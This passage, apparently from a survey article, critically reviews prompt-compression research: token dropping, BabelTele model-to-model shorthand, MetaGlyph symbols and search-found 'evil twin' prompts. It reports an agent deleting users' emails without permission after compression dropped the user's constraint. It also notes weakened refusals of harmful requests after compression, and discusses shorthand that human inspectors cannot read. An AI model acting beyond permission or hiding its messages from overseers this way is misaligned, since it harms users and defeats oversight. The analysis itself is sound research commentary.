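Johnson also claims that models still do well on code as long as at least 60% of the tokens remain. This doesn't fit the results on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems described in plain language. Models solved 54.7% of these with the full prompt, 32.3% with 60% of the tokens and 3.7% with 30%.

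In another test, which kept 30% to 50% of the tokens, 86.1% of the failures were errors about undefined names, which Johnson attributes to the loss of function signatures (a function's name and inputs). Adding the signature back after compression raised the share of solved problems from 5.3% to 39.3%. The lost signatures suggest that compressors don't reliably keep surprising code tokens, and the test shows that losing one name can make a whole task fail. Code may survive compression better in other tests because a model can often guess what a common function should do, but it can't guess a number missing from a math problem, such as how many apples a farmer has.

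### Invented details

In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on 13 datasets with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Five of the methods delete words, and the sixth, KiS, rewrites the text. The researchers cut prompts by half where they could set the length. They also checked samples of 120 responses per type of task by hand for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination and the average percentage of hallucinated statements per response.

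| Prompt | Summaries: responses | Summaries: statements | Long-document questions: responses | Long-document questions: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3 | 33 | 8 |
| KiS | 23 | 12 | 41 | 21 |
| SCRL | 21 | 11 | 39 | 18 |
| Selective Context | 19 | 8 | 34 | 17 |
| LLMLingua | 16 | 9 | 31 | 15 |
| LongLLMLingua | 13 | 9 | 24 | 12 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 13 | 8 | 27 | 14 |
| Random deletion | 77 | 42 | 65 | 48 |

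Zhang and colleagues conclude that every method increases hallucination, which is true of the share of statements that are hallucinated. On long documents, though, the three LLMLingua methods led to fewer responses with hallucinations than the original prompt did, but a larger share of the statements in those responses was hallucinated. The share was about a quarter with the original prompt ($8/33$) and about half with LongLLMLingua ($12/24$). The samples are small, so a difference of a few percentage points could be chance.

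One study distinguished hallucinations caused by a change in the prompt's meaning from those caused by missing information, and found that missing information was the main cause. The model often filled the gaps in incomplete sentences with its own material.

Compression also lowered accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K, from 33.7% with the original prompt to 29.7% with LLMLingua and 17.9% with Selective Context. It often helped on long documents, presumably because it removed distracting material. LongLLMLingua raised scores on questions about a single document from 0.149 to 0.301.

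Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of compression on answer length was small and depended on the model. Averaged over all methods, answers grew by about one word for the two OpenAI models, from 57 and 75 words, and shrank by about three words for Claude 3 Haiku, from 125. Jiang and colleagues had earlier reported that LLMLingua led to shorter answers.

They also deleted common words one at a time. Removing "the" made almost no difference, but removing "a" lowered scores. By contrast, the compressor in *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* learned to delete "a" much more often than "the". The two papers used different tasks and models, but their results suggest that a word's apparent lack of content doesn't reliably show whether a model can do without it.

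### Why agents are more fragile

An agent is a model that issues a command and reads the result before choosing the next one. Its commands must follow a fixed format, such as `search[men's shoes size 10]` or `click[Buy Now]` in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A person would understand "search men's shoes 10", but WebShop rejects it. The agent's prompt contains its earlier commands, which also serve as examples of the format, so a compressor that deletes brackets may leave the agent with faulty examples to copy.

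Zhang and Sun (2026), in *AGORA*, tested Selective Context and LLMLingua-2 on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They report results for 17 combinations of task environment, reader model and compressor, with 30 tasks per combination in their main experiments. The mean reward was exactly zero for most combinations, and the highest was 0.033, equivalent to one success in 30 tasks. With uncompressed prompts, three reader models scored between 0.29 and 0.77 in the same two environments. Retraining LLMLingua-2 on agent data didn't help.

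Zhang and Sun's own method, also called AGORA, keeps or deletes whole steps. It always keeps the instructions, the task, the current observation and the last two steps, and a small model then chooses which older steps to add. Across three environments and three reader models, AGORA averaged 0.387, about 92% of the uncompressed score. Keeping only the protected parts gave 0.356, so most of the benefit came from protecting those parts. Zhang and Sun didn't test token dropping with the same parts protected, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from deleting tokens within steps.

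The collapse was also less uniform than the 17 combinations suggest, because they exclude Selective Context's results on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments. Selective Context scored 0.09 to 0.11 there, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 without compression. Choosing whole steps at random did about as badly on ScienceWorld and averaged only 0.043 across all three environments, so keeping commands intact isn't enough if the agent loses the steps it needs.

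Zhang and Sun argue that compressors drop brackets, identifiers and action verbs first because these tokens are predictable. The failures are clear, but their cause is less certain, because Zhang and Sun don't test this explanation with measurements. It also can't fully explain LLMLingua-2, which doesn't rank tokens by predictability.

### Prohibitions and other constraints

Most tests of compression check whether the reader model completes its task, but a model can do that while breaking a rule about how to do it. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) reports that following constraints and getting the content right varied independently as prompts became shorter. The experiment varied prompt length rather than dropping tokens, but its result is a reason not to treat an unchanged task score as evidence that the model still follows the rules. *Compact Constraint Encoding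 for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports no known earlier work on how compression affects compliance with engineering constraints.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether constraints survive token dropping. They wrote 15 constraints, each a user's instruction about how the model should behave for the rest of a session, and added them one at a time to the first user message in contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The contexts came from ordinary chats, agents using tools and long research sessions, with 750 cases of each kind. Another model then judged whether each compressed context still contained the constraint's meaning, and found that none of those compressed with LLMLingua-2 did.

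A single sentence is a tiny part of 100,000 tokens, so this result may not apply to short prompts or light compression. The constraints were also in user messages, where a compressor may be less likely to preserve them than in a system prompt. In a separate experiment with model-written summaries, Wang and colleagues showed that losing a constraint can lead an agent to violate it. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until instructed. It deleted nothing before its context was summarised, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the constraint.

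None of these experiments measures how often a compressor deletes "not", or how often a safety rule in a system prompt survives token dropping. Related evidence comes from methods that replace text with vectors. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often when the requests were compressed this way.

A compressor can protect some words by rule. One filter in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps nouns, verbs, adjectives, question words, numerals and negations, and deletes everything else. It would keep the "not" and the $1500 in the constructed prompt. But it would delete small words that conditions and exceptions often depend on, such as "only" and "after". "Delete accounts only after approval" (another constructed example) would become "delete accounts approval".

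A compressed prompt can differ in meaning from its readable source, even when every token in it came from the source. If a company logs the source and sends the compressed version, an inspector who reads the log may think the model ignored a rule that it never received. An inspector who has only the compressed prompt may blame the sender for an order the sender never wrote, such as one to delete accounts without approval. An inspector who has both texts can find the dropped tokens by comparing them.

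## Shorthand that models write for other models

Token dropping can only delete words, but a language model can also rewrite a text in a shorter form. If no person has to read the result, the model can use any abbreviation, symbol or language it knows.

### GPT-4's notes to itself

In 2023, users of GPT-4 noticed that the model could compress a text into shorthand and later expand it. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, credits Victor Taelin as probably the first to discover this, and reproduces the prompts of another user, gfodor. In one prompt, gfodor tells GPT-4 that its output "does not need to be human readable or understandable" and that it can mix languages, abbreviations, symbols and emoji. In a second prompt, meant for a new session, gfodor presents the shorthand as the model's own language and asks for the original text.

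When people used both the compression and decompression prompts in one session, GPT-4 usually returned the original exactly. This proves little, because GPT-4 could copy the original from earlier in the conversation. In new sessions, GPT-4 restored the chorus of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" every time but made mistakes with the full lyrics. Even the chorus is a poor test, because it was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data and the compressed text may only have had to identify the song.

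A person can also define the shorthand in advance. *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (2023) describes a prompt that told GPT-4 what the commands `cg` and `chg` mean. After that, GPT-4 wrote a small neural network in Python when given `cg Python torch rnn`, and translated it into Rust when given `chg Rust`. Anyone who has the defining prompt can read these commands, whereas the shorthand that gfodor's prompt produces comes with no definitions.

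### BabelTele

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of shorthand, which they call BabelTele, much more thoroughly in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They present it as a way to find out what models can write and read rather than as a rival to other compressors. The compressor is an ordinary commercial or open model with a prompt, so the method needs no training or access to a model's internals.

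The default prompt closely resembles the one from 2023. It describes the task as "Audience ≠ human, but another equally intelligent LLM". The compressor should ignore the grammar of any single language and pick the densest words from all languages. It may replace conjunctions and long sentences with emoji or mathematical symbols. The result should keep every detail and be understandable to any model without a codebook.

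Zhu and colleagues show that models can write this shorthand on request. They claim that models "spontaneously produce" it once the text no longer has to be readable, but their experiments don't show this, because each prompt also suggests a form for the text, whether mixed languages, symbols or a set notation.

The paper includes a complete example, a Chinese appeal judgment about a flat whose buyer was still waiting for her title certificate years after the handover. These are four pieces of it:

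| Shorthand | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `π(Appellee):万小霞` | π stands for the buyer, who won the first case and is now defending the appeal |
| `Δ234≠挂靠(affil), unliable` | The three people appealing say that they did not operate under the developer's licence, and so owe nothing |
| `K silent=>SPC商品房§18.2(Base 368636*4.75%BankRate). Cap 3y pre-suit=>52531` | The contract sets no penalty for lateness, so the Supreme People's Court's housing rules apply: 4.75% a year on 368,636, for at most three years before the lawsuit, or 52,531 |
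| `驳回上诉,维持原判` | Appeal dismissed, original judgment upheld |

Much of this is existing human shorthand. American law students write π for the plaintiff, Δ for the defendant and K for a contract, and the last line is a stock phrase of Chinese courts. A lawyer who reads English and Chinese could follow most of the document. Someone who reads only English could follow the dates, the sums and a note that the first court reached the right outcome, but couldn't read the formal verdict.

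The shorthand also keeps details that token dropping tends to lose. A single ≠ sign records the appellants' denial, and the arithmetic is still correct, since $368{,}636 \times 0.0475 \times 3$ rounds to 52,531.

Other details are less reliable. The buyer's name is Wan Xiaxia in the English excerpt of the source, but Wan Xiaoxia in the shorthand's characters. If the compressor worked from the English text, it had to guess the characters for every name, because different characters can share one English spelling. The shorthand also appears to give the appeal judgment the case number of the first judgment. An inspector without the readable source would have no reason to doubt either detail.

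### How unreadable it is

To measure readability, Zhu and colleagues took ten passages, with three questions each, from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a summary and a BabelTele version of each passage.

| Version | Dale-Chall score | Difficult words | Perplexity (Llama-3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.28 | 35.97% | 9.63 |
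| Summary | 13.51 | 56.34% | 11.32 |
| BabelTele | 16.70 | 80.19% | 176.60 |

The Dale-Chall score estimates how hard an English text is to read. In its standard form, a text with more than 5% difficult words scores

$$0.1579\,d + 0.0496\,s + 3.6365$$

where $d$ is the percentage of words missing from a list of about 3,000 familiar ones and $s$ is the average number of words in a sentence. From the original to BabelTele, $d$ rises by 44.22, which adds 6.98 points. That is more than the whole increase of 6.42, so the score went up entirely because of unfamiliar words. The formula counts a Chinese word or an abbreviation like "liab" as difficult no matter who is reading. It shows that BabelTele isn't ordinary English prose, but that was clear from looking at it.

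Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the passages with eight models. For every model, the BabelTele version had 14 to 22 times the perplexity of the original, while the summaries had about the same perplexity as the originals.

These figures also give a rough check on whether the shorthand kept every detail, as instructed. The logarithm of perplexity gives the average information per token, which by Llama's estimate is 3.3 bits for the originals and 7.5 bits for the shorthand. Shorthand that kept everything, including the exact wording, would therefore need about $3.3/7.5 = 44\%$ as many tokens as the original. In a separate test on documents from LongBench v2, another collection of long texts, Gemini's shorthand used less than 5% as many tokens. At 7.5 bits per token, that is at most about a ninth of the original information. The estimate is crude, since it combines two sets of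 documents and depends on Llama's probabilities, but the gap is so large that the compressor must have discarded a lot.

### The test with human readers

Zhu and colleagues also paid university students to answer the questions after reading either the original passages or the BabelTele versions. The students were less accurate with BabelTele and rated it as harder, while Gemini remained accurate. The paper doesn't state how many students took part, what ratings they gave or which languages they could read.

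The paper gives the accuracies only in a chart. The newsletter arxiviq, in a summary with the same title as the paper, reports that the students scored 56.1% on the originals and 35.8% on BabelTele. Guessing would score 25%, so by these figures the students kept about a third of their advantage over guessing when they read BabelTele. Their low score on the originals suggests that the passages were hard or that some students read them carelessly.

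arxiviq reports that Gemini scored 90.0% on the originals and 98.7% on BabelTele. It would be strange for compression to help this much, and 98.7% isn't a possible score if Gemini answered 30 questions three times, as the paper describes, because one mistake in 90 answers gives 98.9% and two give 97.8%. All four of arxiviq's figures are therefore uncertain. In a larger test in the paper, with 214 QuALITY questions, Gemini did clearly worse on its own shorthand, scoring 88.32% compared with 97.20% on the originals.

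The comparison also put the students at a disadvantage. Gemini had been trained on many languages and was reading its own shorthand, while the students had no key, no practice and apparently no dictionary. A student who didn't know Chinese could fail a question because of one word that a translation tool would have translated. The students didn't read the summaries, so the test can't separate the effect of strange notation from that of having much less text. The test shows that untrained people do badly with BabelTele at first sight. An inspector who knows the languages or has an afternoon to learn the conventions might do much better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

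A model's score can also be too high. QuALITY has been public since 2022 and uses published stories and articles, so some models may remember parts of the texts or questions. Zhu and colleagues didn't report how well the models answer without a passage, so we can't tell how much of the models' accuracy comes from the shorthand.

### Reading another model's shorthand

If BabelTele were a code private to each model, a model would read its own shorthand best. Zhu and colleagues had six models compress the QuALITY passages, then had each model answer the 214 questions from every version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

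| Reader model | Original | GPT's shorthand | Claude's | Gemini's | DeepSeek's | Qwen's | Kimi's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT | 94.4 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
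| Kimi | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 72.0 | 68.7 |

DeepSeek got 202 of the 214 questions right with the original passages, 193 with GPT's shorthand and 149 with Kimi's. It did worse with its own shorthand than with GPT's, and Kimi was the worst of the six models at reading its own. So BabelTele doesn't seem to be a code private to the model that writes it, and an inspector could probably use one company's model to read another's shorthand.

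The choice of compressor mattered much more than the choice of reader model. Average scores ranged from 72% for Kimi's shorthand to 92% for GPT's, but only from 80% to 88% across the readers. This is most likely because the weaker compressors left facts out, which no reader could then recover.

How much a model compresses explains some of this. On LongBench v2, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the tokens, the least of any model, while Gemini removed more than 95%. Kimi and Qwen also removed less than Gemini on that benchmark, but their shorthand was harder to use than Gemini's on QuALITY.

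A bigger reader model didn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini's shorthand to five Qwen models, ranging from one with 14 billion parameters to much larger ones. Accuracy fell by between 10.75 and 14.95 points, and the drop didn't depend consistently on model size. This again suggests that the shorthand didn't contain the missing information.

### The claim of 99.5% fidelity

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues report "99.5% semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Fidelity means accuracy with the shorthand divided by accuracy with the original. In the QuALITY results, two of the 36 pairings reach 99.5%: Claude reading GPT's shorthand and Claude reading its own. Claude answered 202 questions correctly with either shorthand and 203 with the originals.

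The average over all 36 pairings is about 88%, and the lowest is 74%. The 27.9% figure appears only in the abstract, so the paper doesn't tie it to a particular test. It would fit GPT's or Claude's shorthand, since GPT kept about a quarter of the tokens on LongBench v2. The headline is therefore probably the best result rather than a typical one.

A broader experiment supports the more modest claim that, at strong compression, BabelTele preserves more accuracy than either summaries or LLMLingua-2. The experiment used 2,128 questions from QuALITY and 2,586 about council meetings, and each model read text it had compressed itself. The advantage was clearest on the meetings, even though LLMLingua-2 was trained on meetings of this kind.

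It is less clear that unreadability caused the advantage. The BabelTele prompts require the compressor to keep all the information, whereas the summary instructions set a target length. A summariser also told to keep every name and number might have done better.

Zhu and colleagues used thirteen prompts in this experiment to show that the result didn't depend on one particular wording. However, two pairs of prompts have the same text as printed in the appendix. One pair specifies English labels in a fixed layout, such as `if[Cond]->[Act]`, and doesn't mention other languages. A programmer might find its output fairly easy to read, but Zhu and colleagues still count it as BabelTele.

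As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated the work independently. Doing so would be fairly easy, because the appendix contains the full prompts and anyone with access to the models could run them.

### Extra reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and shorthand can make that reasoning longer. On QuALITY, reasoning grew in all 36 pairings. DeepSeek averaged 473 reasoning tokens with the original passages, 773 with GPT's shorthand and 2,493 with Kimi's. Results on LongBench v2 were mixed. Gemini's reasoning fell from 6,268 tokens to 3,727 when it read Qwen's shorthand, while GPT's reasoning grew with every compressor.

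Zhu and colleagues suggest that models reason longer because the evidence is incomplete or hard to find, rather than because they first translate the shorthand into prose. In support of this, models also reasoned longer when given heavily compressed summaries or text compressed with LLMLingua-2, and the increase was often at least as large as with the shorthand.

The extra reasoning can cancel the savings, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. Suppose they cost five times as much, as they do for Claude Sonnet 5, and a passage has 5,000 tokens, which is about average for QuALITY. If GPT's shorthand removes three quarters of the passage, it saves 3,750 input tokens. DeepSeek's 300 extra reasoning tokens cost as much as 1,500 input tokens, which leaves a saving of 2,250. With Kimi's shorthand, the 2,020 extra reasoning tokens cost as much as 10,100 input tokens, about twice the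 price of the whole original passage.

Writing the shorthand also costs money. At the same prices, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 1,250 costs as much as 11,250 input tokens, so even GPT's shorthand breaks even only after five questions. For repeated questions about one text, providers already offer stored prompts at a large discount.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models on five datasets and found a similar problem with "caveman" English, a simpler style that some users recommend for saving tokens. Shortening the prompt this way raised the total cost by about 15% on average, because the models wrote longer responses, and accuracy fell sharply. Asking for short answers cut costs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for most of the commercial models. A user who only wants a lower bill may therefore do better to ask for shorter answers, which also leaves the prompt readable.

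### Agents, memory and very long inputs

Shorthand might be most useful between agents, where no person needs to read each message. Zhu and colleagues ran pairs of agents on a collection of research tasks and compressed the messages they exchanged with BabelTele. When both agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro, compression cut the message tokens by 38.96% and the pair kept 96.6% of its original score. When Gemini was paired with GPT-5.4, it cut the tokens by 44.21% and the pair kept 99.7% of its score.

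The savings are far smaller than with long documents, perhaps because the messages contained less repetition. The test's main gap is that it lacks a readable alternative for comparison. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares several, such as asking the sending agent for a brief summary or passing on only its conclusion, and finds that sending an agent's full reasoning and output is redundant. If plain short messages also save 40%, there is little reason to make them unreadable. Shorter messages aren't always better, though. Agents that passed on only the finished work took more turns, because the messages no longer contained the cues agents used to decide when to stop.

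Agents can also misunderstand improvised shorthand. In *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pairs of agents searched rooms and moved objects together. In preliminary trials, telling them to compress their messages didn't reliably reduce the number of steps they needed, because one agent's abbreviations could be ambiguous to the other. Giving both agents the same small vocabulary and grammar made the messages easier to interpret and cut the average tokens per task from 476 to 79. An inspector could also use the shared vocabulary as a key to the messages.

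The fairest comparison in the BabelTele paper is its test of agent memory. The test used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations split into sessions of about 700 tokens. Gemini compressed each session, and the system retrieved the four most relevant sessions for each question.

| Memory format | Tokens per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original sessions | 2,819.5 | 64.81 |
| Readable summaries | 1,365.6 | 61.05 |
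| BabelTele | 1,382.2 | 62.53 |

The readable summaries and the shorthand were almost the same length, and the shorthand scored 1.48 points higher. Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. If the measured difference is accurate, keeping an agent's memory readable to people lowers the score by about one and a half points, which seems a small loss in most settings.

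Zhu and colleagues also tried BabelTele on collections of code averaging 1.65 million tokens, too long for the reader models to take in. They compressed each collection in chunks and compared this with cutting off whatever didn't fit. Compression gave higher accuracy for all three reader models, raising GLM-5.1's from 62.07% to 72.41%, for example. But all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/29, so the test probably had only 29 questions, in which case the gains are two, three and one more correct answers. They didn't try readable summaries here, which would also have let the models see more of the code.

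### MetaGlyph and the problem of instructions

In nearly all of these tests, the facts were in shorthand and the instructions were in ordinary language. A model that can find a date in BabelTele might still fail to obey a rule written in symbols. *Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages* (van Gassen, 2026) tested instructions written in a small symbolic language called MetaGlyph.

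MetaGlyph takes its symbols from mathematics and logic. To select the mammals from a list but leave out the birds, a user would write something like `items ∈(mammal) ∩ ¬(bird) ⇒ select`. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", ¬ means "not", ∩ means both conditions apply, and ⇒ introduces the action. The prompt doesn't explain the symbols, because the aim was to test whether models had already learned their meanings in training.

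van Gassen gave eight models the same tasks in prose, in MetaGlyph and in a control version with meaningless symbols. The MetaGlyph prompts were 62% to 81% shorter. But the count is of units separated by spaces, so `∈(mammal)` counts as one. A model's own tokenizer would probably split it into several tokens, which makes the real saving smaller.

Most of the models didn't follow the symbols reliably. The results give the share of cases in which each symbol had its intended effect:

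- For ∈, the best model was GPT-5.2 with 91.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash managed 49.9%, and two of the smaller open models 0%.
- For ⇒, Kimi K2 reached 98.1% and Gemini 33.5%. All the other models with results scored zero.
- For ∩, GPT-5.2 was best with 21.4%, and no other model exceeded 3%.
- A plain arrow, →, meant to show that one thing should be turned into another, failed every time with every model.

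Models often read a row of conditions as a simple list or ignored the negation. A rule about what to leave out can therefore fail, as it can with token dropping, but here the "not" is still in the prompt and anyone who knows the notation can see it.

Van Gassen ran out of credit before finishing the GPT-5.2 tests, and gives two figures, 99% and 18%, for the share of that model's selection answers that the scoring program could read. The measure of how often prose and symbol prompts led to identical output also seems too strict. On selection tasks, Kimi K2 was right 90.8% of the time with prose and 100% with symbols, yet the outputs matched in only 8% of cases, so the mismatches must mostly be differences in format. The models van Gassen tested are also older than those in the BabelTele tests, and newer ones may follow the notation better.

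Another option is to explain the notation. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes a compressor that follows a 430-line specification with about 40 symbols, each with a single meaning. The specification allows at most three symbols in a row, because in early versions even GPT-4 couldn't interpret denser chains.

A person who remembers some school mathematics can read MetaGlyph's line about mammals and birds, although most of the models van Gassen tested couldn't follow it reliably. BabelTele is much harder for people to read, but models can answer most questions about a text written in it. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether a model obeys a prohibition written in BabelTele, and they warn that converting a text to BabelTele could change its effect unexpectedly, including in safety-critical uses.

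## Nonsense-looking prompts found by automatic search

A program can also find a compressed prompt by trial and error. It tries strings of tokens, measures how the reader model behaves with each one, and keeps whatever works best. The result can look like random typing.

### How the search works

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that have the same effect as an ordinary prompt. They measured the effect by KL divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order from Jiang and colleagues' compression objective. This order makes the divergence easy to estimate. The program samples answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that the reader model gives to the original prompt $x$, then checks how probable each answer is with a candidate string $\tilde{x}$:

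$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x) \,\|\, P(y \mid \tilde{x})\big) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ln P(y_i \mid x) - \ln P(y_i \mid \tilde{x})\big]$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the program only has to find the string that makes the sampled answers most probable.

The search starts from one string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help at each position. It tests a sample of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Trying every string would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens.

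This procedure doesn't favour readable strings, and unreadable ones are far more common. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies a much simpler case, models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, where researchers can rank every possible prompt by KL divergence. Many prompts scored almost as well as the best one, and allowing longer prompts increased their number. If language models are similar, a search could end on any of many good strings, few of which would make sense to a person.

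Limiting the prompt's length turns the search into compression. For example, the program might be allowed only 50 tokens to match a 500-token prompt. Melamed and colleagues suggested penalizing length for this purpose but didn't test it, and most of their prompts were single sentences with little to cut.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, did limit prompt length, replacing passages averaging 39.3 tokens with strings of ten, a ratio of about 3.9x. But each string only had to make the model produce one particular continuation, which averaged 8.4 tokens. The strings were longer, on average, than the text they produced, and they may not match the original passages in any other respect. Strings shorter than ten tokens usually failed to produce even that continuation.

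### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues took 100 prompts from a set of instructions and sampled 100 answers to each from Vicuna 7B, an open chat model. They call the strings found by search "evil twins" of the original prompts. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 to guess each prompt from its answers.

| Original prompt | String found by search | Divergence | Divergence of GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
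| Describe the star formation process. | `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect` | 4.4 | 16.3 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | `Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno` | 3.7 | 19.4 |

A divergence of 4.4 means that the original prompt's answers are typically about 80 times less probable with the found string. With GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", they are about 12 million times less probable. The found string is much closer to the original than the guess is, but it isn't equivalent.

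The strings also contain meaningful words, some of them in other languages. "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the second string contains "aerate soil", "two" and "ways", which is nearly the whole request. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", one search produced a string with the Spanish word for "when", the word "nuclear" and the beginning of a Russian word for "used". An inspector with a translation tool could guess the subject of many of these prompts.

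Some of the readable words come from the starting point. The search result beat GPT-4's guess for 92% of prompts when the search started from that guess, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making the strings more readable. Restricting the search to tokens found in English text removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens and made no significant difference to the results, so the foreign characters seem to be unnecessary. Adding a term that rewards fluent text produced strings that did worse than unrestricted ones on 70% of prompts, though the best string for the question about atomic weapons came from the fluent search and contained "when atomic weapons född used".

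The twins often worked on other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt, and gave the top score to 71 of the 100 responses from Vicuna 7B itself, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These models are old. Melamed and colleagues also didn't test the recognisable words from each twin on their own, so we can't tell how much the rest of the string contributed.

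### Two to five tokens for a whole task

In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to choose prompt tokens one by one, and rewarded it based on how well the reader model did a task with the resulting prompt. The method doesn't try to match an original prompt, and it needs no access to the reader model's internals.

Their main test used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, to classify reviews and news articles, with 16 labelled examples per class for training. Over seven datasets, five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, two-token prompts 74.4%, and short handwritten prompts 68.6%. For written instructions with definitions of the labels, the paper reports an average of 58.5%, but the seven scores it lists average 66.7%.

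The handwritten prompt for reviews was "It was", and the model then filled in a word such as "terrible" or "great". The learned prompts were therefore little or no shorter than the handwritten ones. They show that nonsense can work better than a sensible phrase, at least for a model not trained to follow instructions.

In another test, GPT-2 XL had to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones or the reverse. One learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", from which a person could hardly guess the task. Restricting the search to fluent text cut the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. One fluent prompt for making reviews positive was "I love my life (", which is easy to read but still doesn't show what the model has to do.

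Deng and colleagues also moved two-token prompts between models of the RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. Accuracy on a two-way task ranged from about 59% to 91% across pairs of models. Prompts learned on small models worked about as well or better on large ones, but those learned on large models did much worse on small ones.

Melamed and colleagues report the opposite for Pythia, a family of open models, partly because of how they measured it. They compared a string's divergence on the new model with its divergence on the model it came from, and small Pythia models tend to have lower divergences anyway. A fairer comparison is with strings found on the new model itself. By that measure, divergence was 44% higher for strings moved from the smallest model to the largest, and 35% higher for strings moved the other way.

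### A search that can only delete

*Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar reward to real compression. If a prompt of $L$ tokens shrinks to $\tilde{L}$, the compressor receives

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \tilde{L}/L & \text{if the answers match closely} \\ -0.01 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A close match means a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.9 between the answers to the full and compressed prompts. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Training compared only the first 30 tokens of each answer, so later differences did not affect the reward.

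The researchers left grammar out of the reward because this might allow shorter prompts. The output is still readable because the compressor can only delete tokens. For example, it shortens "Write a story that begins with the following sentence" to "Write a story begins sentence". Leaving readability out of the objective produces nonsense only if the compressor can also insert any token.

Because of this restriction, the method removed only 24.6% of the tokens on average, a compression ratio of 1.3x. A compressor trained with GPT-2 XL also worked with other models. ChatGPT compared answers to the compressed and full prompts, and a score of 50% means that it preferred each equally often. The compressor scored 49.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 47.3% with Llama 2 7B and 43.7% with Falcon 7B.

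### Strings that models can translate back

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, instead used a program to search for the string from which two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, were most likely to reconstruct the original text. The search started with the original words in random order and some added exclamation marks. The resulting strings can be longer than the originals, so this isn't compression, but it tests how well models read nonsense-looking text.

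Duan and colleagues asked ordinary questions about two sets of texts: 100 statements about invented companies and people, which models couldn't know from training, and 100 fairly easy maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Reader models | Text | Original | Shuffled words | Found string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two used in the search | Invented facts | 93 | 48 | 90 |
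| The two used in the search | Maths | 74 | 16 | 31 |
| Five others | Invented facts | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Five others | Maths | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The strings worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4o, for example, scored 88% on the invented facts and 53% on the maths.

The maths results are harder to interpret. One problem gives starfish 5 arms each and a seastar 14, but the string found by the search contains `14' starfish`, which suggests that the starfish have 14. GSM8K is public, so some models may have memorised the problems. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the found strings' whole advantage over shuffled words, since shuffled words could also have triggered recall of a memorised problem.

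Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions they had shortened and then converted into such strings. These models' responses to ordinary instructions were preferred about as often as those of models trained on the readable versions. A model can learn a lot from the answers alone, which makes this result less surprising. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5% after training with either version and 58.2% after training without instructions. The strings made a bigger difference for Llama 3 70B, which scored 74.8% with them and 63.1% without instructions.

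### Keywords or hidden statistics

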